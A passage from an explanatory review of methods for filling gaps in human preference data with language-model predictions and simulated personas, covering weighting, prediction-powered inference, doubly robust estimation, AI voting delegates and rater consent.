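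The last factor, 1/P_c, can become very large. With an average error of 0.8 for both the groups and the cluster, A(x) and 1/T(c) are each 1.25. If the cluster contains 2% of raters, 1/P_c is 50 and the weight is about 78. Unless the researcher rescales or caps the weights, one simulated rating would count as much as 78 real ones. The formula also gives the most weight to groups with the fewest real ratings, for which the estimate of the language model's error is least reliable. Because P_c measures how rare a demographic profile is, the formula wouldn't favour someone like Dalia, who has unusual judgments but ordinary demographics.

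No combination of real and simulated ratings worked best for every kind of rating. Results on offensiveness and safety improved most when Xu and colleagues trained on both together, with or without the special weights. Adding randomly chosen personas often worked better than adding the curated mix. On politeness, the curated mix with weights had the lowest error but barely improved on real ratings alone. No combination improved results on the doctor-patient ratings, and the curated mix did worst there.

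Mixing real and simulated ratings helped only on the two of the four datasets where LLaMA predicted ratings more accurately than the mean did. Xu and colleagues suggest that simulated ratings help when raters disagree a lot, but this explanation fits the results less well. Agreement was equally low on the doctor-patient and offensiveness ratings (both had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.287, where 1 is perfect), yet only offensiveness improved. Four datasets are too few to settle the question, but it is easy to compare LLaMA's accuracy with the mean's before training.

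The improvement on safety needs a different explanation. Each conversation already had 123 real ratings, so adding predicted ones could hardly give a better idea of how people react to it. The predicted ratings may have helped through shrinkage, by keeping the model from fitting the real ratings too closely.

These tests used real people's ratings of new texts, mostly from raters who also appeared in the training data. The researchers averaged the errors by demographic group, so the results don't show whether raters with minority views gained or lost. Xu and colleagues advise using simulated ratings sparingly on personal subjects such as medical care and never as a substitute for ratings from a diverse group of people.

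### Training on simulated preferences

Several projects on chatbot preferences have replaced human raters almost entirely. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built a testbed of 1,586 invented personas. They started from individual records in US census data, added personality traits and values, and used GPT-4 to write further details and remove self-contradictory profiles. They also took 3,868 prompts from PRISM that GPT-4 rated as likely to divide opinion, and assigned them to personas at random.

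Castricato and colleagues created 317,200 comparisons, 200 per persona. For each comparison, GPT-4 answered a prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit that persona. The researchers assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 judged the pairs in the persona's role, it preferred the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

The rewritten response always wins, so a reward model could get every comparison right by recognizing rewritten text, without learning anything about the personas. A better test would also compare a response rewritten for Dalia with one rewritten for Amara, and check that the model reverses its choice when the rater changes.

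To validate the testbed, 80 people each imitated one of 20 personas and chose between responses. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa. This is evidence that people and GPT-4 interpret a written description similarly, but it doesn't show that a real person who fits the description would make those choices. Castricato and colleagues then used a language model to judge how well other language models tailored their answers to the personas, and did not train a reward model.

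In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated over a million simulated preferences and used them to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to infer a user's tastes from a few earlier choices. For general questions, they created 1,500 personas from combinations of age, gender and location. They then tested the trained model on real people.

Many of these personas were too vague to determine a choice, so GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the persona that would explain the pick. This gives personas traits that don't follow from their demographics, which should reduce stereotyping. It also makes them very consistent, with the average entropy of their choices falling from 0.64 to 0.13, or roughly from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. Real people are much less predictable, as the retests in the previous section show. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when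 the simulated users disagreed with each other too much, so the training data may have contained few users with very unusual tastes.

In the human study, 50 people first made nine choices between responses. They then made 11 more, each between a response tailored to the first nine choices and one from a comparison model. They preferred the tailored response 68% of the time over the original Llama model and 72% of the time over a version trained on varied responses without personalization. Simulated users had preferred it over the original model 83% of the time, so the simulation probably overstated the benefit.

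The human study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from personalization, because neither comparison model was trained on everyone's pooled preferences. Singh and colleagues tested such a model on simulated users, and it beat the original Llama 72% of the time without any information about the individual user. That is about two thirds of FSPO's improvement over an even split. This is consistent with PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues found that personalized training had only a small advantage over pooled training. The human study also covered only everyday recommendations, such as travel and films, and left out questions about values, where minority views may matter most.

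Singh and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.8% on PRISM's real preferences, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. This 21-point gap is far larger than the gaps in the other PRISM results described so far. Given the formatting error in LoRe's code, a result this high needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

Other projects use simulated raters in a similar way, but their data give less evidence about real people. *Drift* (2025) used GPT-4 to score answers in the role of ten personas, so tests on that dataset measure agreement with GPT-4's portrayal of those personas. *PersRM-R1* (2025) uses language models to expand a few examples of each real user's writing into training data for a personalized reward model. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) simulated the preferences of 1,000 invented Americans to train an assistant that offers help unprompted, and checked whether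 the simulated data were plausible for the population as a whole.

Basing simulated preferences on real answers may help. *PLURAL* (2026) generates preference data from people's answers to international surveys about values. In a test for India, these data worked better than data from invented personas that mentioned India. The full survey-based dataset was much larger than the roughly 5,500 comparisons from the invented personas, and *PLURAL* attributes part of that dataset's advantage to its size.

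Language-model labels have been most successful where the aim is a single reward model for everyone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human-guided language models to label and filter 40 million comparisons, and kept 26 million. The largest resulting reward model ranked first among open models on seven benchmarks of qualities such as correctness, safety and general human preference. These benchmarks measure agreement with a shared standard, so a model could score well while predicting the common view for every rater.

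| Work | Source of the preferences | Who judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driss and colleagues | Arena users and Gemini 3 Flash | Arena users |
| Castricato and colleagues | GPT-4 with personas | a language model |
| Singh and colleagues | language models with personas | language models and 50 real people |
| *Drift*, on its persona dataset | GPT-4 with personas | GPT-4 with the same personas |
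| Kirk and colleagues | PRISM raters | 530 returning PRISM raters |

Using simulated raters for both training and testing can hide their errors. Suppose a language model wrongly predicts that Dalia prefers a religious reply to every question. A chatbot trained on those predictions will give her religious replies even when she asks about tax returns, and the simulated Dalia will approve of them. Detecting the error requires judgments from Dalia herself.

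### A procedure for mixing

The following steps would show whether predicted judgments help, and for whom:

1. Set aside real judgments for choosing the weight and others for the final test. Keep both from the reward model and from the method that predicts the missing judgments.
2. Train on the remaining real judgments alone, once with a pooled model and once with a model of individual raters.
3. Fill the empty cells using real judgments only, and keep the predictions as probabilities.
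4. Train on the mixture with several weights for the predicted judgments, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Use the same number of training steps each time and repeat each run with different random seeds.
5. Compare the results with real data alone for each rater type, and separately for judgments that opposed the majority.
6. Choose a weight by a rule fixed in advance, then run the final test once, on real judgments alone.

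The baseline in step 2 has to be strong. On PRISM, Raj trained a pooled reward model with 7 billion parameters on 21,474 real comparisons from 1,113 people. It correctly predicted 64% of choices by 278 people outside the training data, about three percentage points more than a similar model with half a billion parameters. If a mixture beat only the smaller model, the weak baseline might explain the result. Raj's split tests predictions for new people, so a researcher also has to hold out some of Dalia's own judgments to test whether filling in her row helps predict her other choices.

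One possible rule for step 6 is to exclude any weight that makes the model noticeably less accurate for any rater type than training on real data alone, then choose the remaining weight with the highest average accuracy. In the example with Amara and Dalia, limiting added error to two points would allow a weight of 0.05 but not equal weights. If a minority type has too few judgments to show that a weight is harmless, training on real data alone is safer.

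Step 3 also rules out refilling the matrix with a model trained on the filled version. Suppose Dalia's ten real judgments favour religious replies 70% of the time and the average rater's rate is 35%. For her 90 empty cells, a method predicts a rate of about 53%, halfway between the two. If it then treats the filled cells as real and repeats the process, its prediction falls to 45%, then 41%, and settles near 38%.

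Xu and colleagues cite research in which keeping the original data in the mixture prevented model collapse, the breakdown that can occur when models train repeatedly on generated data. In this example, Dalia's real judgments stay in the matrix throughout. They keep her prediction from falling all the way to 35%, but it still loses nine tenths of the difference between her and the average rater.

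## Estimating what a population prefers from a filled matrix

Researchers can also use a filled matrix to estimate what a whole population prefers, such as the share of people who favour religious replies to messages of distress. This works even if many cells are wrong, provided the errors balance out overall and within any group the researchers report separately. Researchers often don't need to fill the matrix to make these estimates, and when they do use predictions, they can correct them with a sample of real judgments.

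### Whose judgments count

Suppose 100 raters could each have judged 50 items. The 80 raters in the majority judged all 50, and the 20 in the minority judged 10 each. The minority raters are 20% of the people but supplied only 200 of the 4,200 judgments, or 4.8%. In a full matrix, they would account for 1,000 of the 5,000 cells, or 20%.

Suppose also that majority raters choose the religious reply 10% of the time and minority raters 90% of the time. If every rater counts equally, the true share is 26%. Four ways of estimating it give these results:

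| Method | Minority raters' share of the weight | Estimated share for the religious reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the real judgments | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Fill the empty cells accurately | 20% | 26% |
| Fill the empty cells with the majority's choice | 20% | 11.6% |
| Give every rater the same total weight | 20% | 26% |

Accurate imputation restores the minority's influence. Filling the empty cells with the majority's choice only appears to restore it, because 800 of the 1,000 cells in the minority's rows then don't reflect those raters' views. The resulting estimate is further from the truth than one made from the unfilled matrix.

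The last method, reweighting, needs no invented judgments. Each minority judgment counts five times, because each minority rater gave a fifth as many judgments as each majority rater. The researcher needs to know only who made each judgment, not which type of rater they are. A researcher who knows the types can also correct for recruiting them out of proportion to the population. If the minority were 30% of the population but 20% of the raters, each minority rater would count 1.5 times and each majority rater 0.875 times.

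Filling each rater's empty cells with that rater's own average would give the same 26%. A filled matrix therefore improves on reweighting only if its predictions add information beyond those averages, such as how the items a rater didn't judge differ from the ones they did.

Reweighting assumes that the ten items each minority rater judged resemble the other forty, which is reasonable if software assigned them at random but not if raters chose them. It also makes the estimate less precise. A standard approximation divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights, and by this measure the 4,200 weighted judgments are equivalent to about 2,800 equally weighted ones. On average, only four of the twenty minority raters judged each item, and those four have to represent the whole group. If none of them judged an item, there is nothing to reweight, and their view of it can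 only be predicted.

### Correcting predictions with real judgments

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to use predictions without trusting them. It applies an old idea from survey sampling, as *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out. The researcher averages the predictions over everything, measures their average error on a sample with real judgments, and adds that error back:

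estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

The first sum covers all N predictions f_j. The second covers the n cases that also have a real judgment y_i.

Suppose a model predicts how likely people are to choose response a on each of 10,000 items, and its predictions average 0.76. The researcher picks 100 of the items at random and asks one randomly chosen person about each. The predictions for these items average 0.74, but only 60 of the 100 people choose a. The predictions are 0.14 too high on average, so the estimate is 0.76 − 0.14 = 0.62.

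The real judgments alone would give 0.60. The estimate is slightly higher because the 100 items had, by chance, lower predictions than the rest, which suggests that the sample had slightly too few items on which people favour a.

If the model had predicted 0.76 for every item, the estimate would be 0.76 + (0.60 − 0.76) = 0.60, the same as from the real judgments alone. Predicting the same value for every item therefore neither improves nor worsens the estimate.

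The correction narrows the confidence interval when the prediction errors vary less than the judgments do. With a very large number of predictions, the variance of the estimate is roughly Var(y − f) / n, compared with Var(y) / n for real judgments alone. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, express the gain as an effective sample size. If well-calibrated predictions explain a share R² of the variance in people's judgments, then

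effective sample size ≈ n / (1 − R²)

If predictions explain 10% of the variance, 100 judgments give as precise an estimate as 111 would without predictions. If they explain 40%, the equivalent is 167 judgments. In the example, the standard error would fall from 4.9 percentage points to 4.6 in the first case and 3.8 in the second.

Poor predictions can widen the interval. If the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.2 but were unrelated to people's choices, the standard error would rise to 5.3 points. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions, down to zero if they are useless. According to its theory and experiments, the result is essentially never worse than using real judgments alone.

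### How much predictions add in practice

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, one on opinions and one on health. They used census data to predict answers for people outside the surveys. Models trained on survey answers raised the effective sample size for averages by about 7% to 12%, and language models raised it by less. With a 10% increase, 1,000 real answers would give an average as precise as 1,100 would without the method.

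Another approach treats a model's prediction as equivalent to a fixed number of extra respondents. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to estimate the share of a population that would choose each answer to 961 survey questions. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate on average as a random sample of 23 people. On 250 newer poll questions, which no model could have seen in training, it was as accurate as a sample of 49. Combining all 16 models on the older questions raised the equivalent sample size only from 23 to 25 because the models made largely the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

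These extra people help most in small studies. Adding 23 people to a sample of 50 is a large gain, but in a sample of 1,000, a 10% improvement from correction is equivalent to adding 100. Correction also removes the predictions' average error on the question, whereas counting a prediction as 23 people leaves its error in the estimate. For the best model, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the squared error, and a researcher can't tell in advance whether a new question is one of them.

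Both studies concern survey answers, and choices between chatbot responses may be easier or harder to predict. A researcher can find out by calculating R² on a few hundred held-out judgments.

### Two conditions for a valid correction

The model must not have been trained on the judgments used to measure its error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake double-dipping and shows that it produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. A model that had memorized all 100 judgments in the example would have no error on them. The correction would then be zero, and the estimate would stay at the average prediction, however wrong that was. LoRe nearly memorized its training choices on Community Alignment, so its correction would be close to zero if those choices were used to measure its error.

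This is a particular danger with a filled matrix, since the method that fills it usually learns from all the real judgments. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a solution that doesn't permanently set any judgments aside. The researcher divides them into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, measures its errors on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used to measure errors. Researchers who train their own model also need human data for both training and correction, but on a larger scale. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that a team that uses all its human answers for fine-tuning has none left for correction.

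The real judgments must also be representative, so that the errors in the sample are typical of the errors elsewhere. Song and colleagues found that when judgments were missing not at random, every method they tested was biased, including using the real judgments alone.

### Why each group needs its own real judgments

A correction that makes the population estimate right can still leave the estimate for every group wrong. In the earlier example of two rater types, the true figures are 0.9 for type A and 0.2 for type B. A prediction of 0.76 for everyone is right on average, so the overall correction is zero even though the prediction is wrong for both types.

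Judgments from type B raters would reveal this, and the corrected estimate for them would be 0.76 + (0.20 − 0.76) = 0.20. But 100 randomly chosen judgments include only about 20 from type B, which gives a standard error of 9 points. Reducing it to 5 points requires 64 type B judgments, or about 320 judgments chosen at random from all raters.

The groups with the fewest judgments may also need the largest corrections. In a test on DICES, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that a language model's error rose steadily as the group it was asked about became more specific, and generally rose as the group became less common.

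Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimated how different age groups rate the offensiveness and politeness of short texts. They compared estimates from GPT-5.2's ratings alone with estimates corrected using 200 human ratings. They sampled the human ratings either at random or by taking more from the groups for which they expected GPT-5.2 to be least accurate. The table gives the average error in percentage points for raters aged 50 and over and across all three age groups.

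| Method | Offensiveness, 50+ | Offensiveness, all ages | Politeness, 50+ | Politeness, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with examples | 24.5 | 14.2 | 16.3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with a persona prompt | 28.4 | 19.7 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| Corrected, random sample | 5.6 | 3.9 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Corrected, targeted sample | 5.2 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 7.1 |

On offensiveness, correction removed most of the error for older raters. On politeness, the random sample contained only about nine ratings from people over 50, and correcting with so few was no better than using the persona prompt. Targeting raised that number to twelve and helped a little, but it made the average across age groups worse on both tasks.

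Targeting also leaves some groups with fewer ratings. On offensiveness, the number of ratings from Black raters fell from about nine to seven. Because the sampling rule relied on demographics, it couldn't have directed more questions to people like Dalia.

According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the number of human judgments a study needs depends on factors including the subgroup, how much the outcome varies and how unequal the weights are. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* proposes using earlier surveys to predict which new questions will have the most variable prediction errors, and collecting more human answers to those questions.

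An accurate overall result can partly make up for a shortage of group data. When Bang, Kim and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 about subgroups in weekly US polls, its estimates were as accurate as polling 27 members of the group. Adding the real result for the whole population to the prompt raised that to 163 members. Most of the gain came from simple arithmetic. If the model predicts 40% support overall and 55% in the group, and the real overall figure is 30%, the corrected group estimate is 30 + 15 = 45%. This removes any error that the two predictions share, but keeps any error in the predicted 15-point gap. The subgroups were demographic and political groups that pollsters routinely report, so the result may not apply to rater types that nobody has named. Bang, Kim and colleagues still advise keeping full human samples for populations with little presence online.

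### When the real judgments are not a random sample

Preference data rarely come from a random sample. A doubly robust estimator therefore uses two models: one predicts the judgments, and the other estimates how likely each kind of rater was to supply one. It works like the correction above, except that each error gets a weight α:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ α_i (y_i − f_i)

The weight is large for raters who are common in the population but rare in the sample. Suppose that of 100 real judgments, 95 come from type A and 5 from type B. If the model predicts 0.76 for everyone, the ordinary correction gives an estimate of about 0.87, which is 11 points too high. Type B makes up 20% of the population but 5% of the sample, so the prediction errors for type B get a weight of 4, and those for type A get 0.84. The weighted errors then cancel, and the estimate is the correct 0.76.

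If the predictions were right for each type, their errors would average zero within each type, and even bad weights would not bias the estimate. So the estimate is right if either model is right. If both are wrong, their errors partly offset each other. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 for type B instead of 0.2, and the researcher gives type B a weight of 2 instead of 4. The average prediction is 0.80, which is 0.04 too high, and the correction removes half of that error because the weight is half what it should be.

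*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with imperfect persona ratings from language models. The aim was to estimate the average rating one population would give a set of conversations, using ratings of different conversations by a different mix of people, some of whom had dropped out.

The PRISM test used 1,000 real conversations but no human ratings. GPT-5 generated 50 ratings of each conversation, and the researchers treated these as the human ratings. They made the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to GPT-5's. The DICES test used 25 real human ratings of each of 300 conversations. Most of its persona ratings were also altered copies of the human ones, though a further experiment used ratings from four language models. The table shows average results. Coverage is how often the confidence interval contained the true average,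 and should be 95%.

| Method | PRISM, error on a 100-point scale | PRISM, coverage | DICES, error on a 4-point scale | DICES, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the available ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Ordinary correction (PPI++) | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

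The doubly robust estimates were the most accurate, but their intervals were still too narrow on the dataset with real human ratings. Reweighting alone did very badly on PRISM, probably because the researchers had to estimate the weights from the text of the conversations and many rater traits. This problem doesn't arise in the example with 80 and 20 raters, because the weights there can be calculated by counting judgments.

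With real language models as personas, the correlation between persona and human ratings ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5, and better personas led to better coverage. The method could therefore make use of fairly weak predictions. But all these results are for an average over all raters, so they don't show whether estimates for minority groups would be good.

Guerdan and colleagues also assume that people with the same recorded traits would judge an item the same way on average, whether or not they are in the sample. This fails if people like Dalia avoid certain items while people like Bruno, who have the same demographics, do not. Weighting also can't correct the estimate if a type of rater never took part.

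### Votes cast for absent people

Research on voting has gone further than research on preferences in using models to answer for absent people. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) studied groups that make a long series of decisions in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*. Some voting rules give more influence to people who have often lost, so that a minority gets its way from time to time. These rules work poorly when people miss votes, because an absent person looks like someone who approves of nothing.

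The researchers simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority and 6 in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Each voter had a delegate, a small model that learned from that voter's past votes how much the voter cared about each of five features, such as cost. The delegate voted only when its voter was absent. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times and measured how unequal the voters' influence was and the longest run of rounds in which a voter approved of no winning option.

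With delegates, both measures were usually close to what they would have been if everyone had voted, and much better than when absent voters didn't count. This held until voters missed more than about half the rounds, which left the delegates too few real votes to learn from.

The test favoured the delegates because the simulated voters weighed the features as the delegates assumed and never changed their tastes. Real people might care about something outside the five features. The result shows what is possible when each person has a decent record and the model of their taste has the right form.

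Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, compared emulated votes with real people's choices in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Their survey data covered a total of 10,912 respondents who reported voting for one of the two main candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each person's vote from their race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, but were given no past votes.

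For 2020, both models got about 85% of votes right. They missed the overall Democratic share by 3.1 points (Claude) and 1.4 points (Llama). Errors for some groups were much larger:

- Both models put the Democratic share among Native American voters nearly 14 points too high, though the sample contained only 89 of them.
- Claude put the Democratic share among men 8.5 to 10.6 points too low in the three elections and the share among women 3.3 to 8.6 points too high. The emulated gender gap was about three times the real one.
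- Both models also put the Democratic share too low among voters with no more than a high school education in every election.

Asking Claude the same question repeatedly didn't correct its mistakes, because it gave the same answer all five times for over 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial community raised its error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

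Removing a trait from the profile sometimes made the group estimates more accurate. Without gender, Claude's largest error for men or women fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points. But without race, its average error across racial groups rose from 4.3 to 6.1 points, and its estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters was 18.5 points too low. Accuracy on individual votes barely changed in either case, so checking it would not have revealed these effects. A researcher who simulates raters has to test each trait against real judgments from the groups concerned, because principle alone can't settle which traits to include.

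For preference data, comparing the two studies again suggests that a rater's own judgments are more useful than a profile, provided the record is long enough. The real votes also show how errors can remain after pooling. A reward model trained on Claude's emulated electorate would get the overall balance nearly right but would still learn a difference between men and women three times as large as the real one.

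How a system combines the judgments also matters. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that simple majority decisions can be much more vulnerable to wrong guesses about absent voters than are voting methods designed to spread influence more fairly.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training on pooled comparisons can favor an option with a lower average score. In one example, three equally common types of people judge summaries. The first type gives long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 point and the others 0. Long and short summaries average 1.33 points each, and medium ones average 1. But by the Bradley-Terry formula, a medium summary wins 50.3% of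 comparisons with either a long or a short one, so training on anonymous choices would rank medium summaries first.

With a reward model for each type of rater, a researcher can average the scores and use the result to relabel the data. This is an advantage of modeling raters if the models are accurate. But Shirali and colleagues consider the choice of average both a social and a technical question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They also argue that nobody should use the trained model to represent what a population wants, even when the estimation is sound.

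### Consent to a predicted judgment

If a model predicts that Dalia would choose b on item 3, a b entered in her row looks like her own answer, and it is false if she would have chosen a. A statement that the model expects her to choose b can be true whatever she thinks. This difference matters more when every cell counts as a vote on how a chatbot should behave than when predictions only make an average more precise and real judgments correct it, since in the second case nobody's answer depends on the predictions.

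*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues against inferred votes. People who cast a vote decide for themselves how their preference will count. When a system infers their preference from other things they said, they can't easily see how, and they can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand.

One reply is that leaving people out is also unfair. Shah and colleagues reject the idea that absent voters have tacitly agreed to whatever the others decide, since those voters may have been ill or unable to attend. This applies even more to preference data, where most cells are empty because the rater never saw the item. But a rater who saw an item and skipped it may have been refusing to answer, in which case filling the cell would override her decision.

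Proposals for AI representatives suggest what proper authorization would involve. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) compares an AI representative to a lawyer a person hires, rather than to a digital copy of the person. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) similarly describes many agents, each controlled by its own human, instead of one system that speaks for everybody. *Habermolt* (2026) sets three conditions: people write their own input, the agent acts for them only when they are absent, and they can inspect and correct what it said.

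Ordinary preference datasets don't meet these conditions. Raters agree to judge certain items for pay, and they never see the judgments that a model later adds to their rows. Collectors could ask raters for permission to make these predictions and explain what they are for. They could also invite raters back to judge some of the predicted items. It would be best to hide each prediction until the rater has answered, so that it doesn't influence her. Her answers would correct her row and provide new held-out judgments for measuring the method's errors.

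An invented rater can't consent, and the question there is whose preferences the row is supposed to represent. Mehrotra and colleagues warn against substituting demographic personas for people from the group. They also point out that a group's average doesn't determine any one member's opinion, so a researcher should not copy a corrected estimate for older raters into an older rater's row as her opinion.

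Whatever the raters agreed to, later users of the data need to be able to tell predictions from answers. A record for Dalia's cell on item 3 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | predicted (the alternatives being "observed", "skipped" and "simulated rater") |
| Value | 83% chance of b |
| Method | name, version and date of the model |
| Evidence | 2 real judgments by this rater, 2 real judgments of this item |
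| Permission | rater agreed to predictions for research estimates only |

Keeping the real judgments in a separate file lets anyone remove the predictions and start again. It also prevents a later model from being trained on the predictions by accident.

Published estimates need the same information in a shorter form. In the example at the start of this section, a researcher who filled the matrix could report that 26% of choices favour the religious reply and that 800 of the 1,000 minority cells are predictions. Readers would then know that the minority's 20% share of the matrix is based on 200 real judgments from 20 people.
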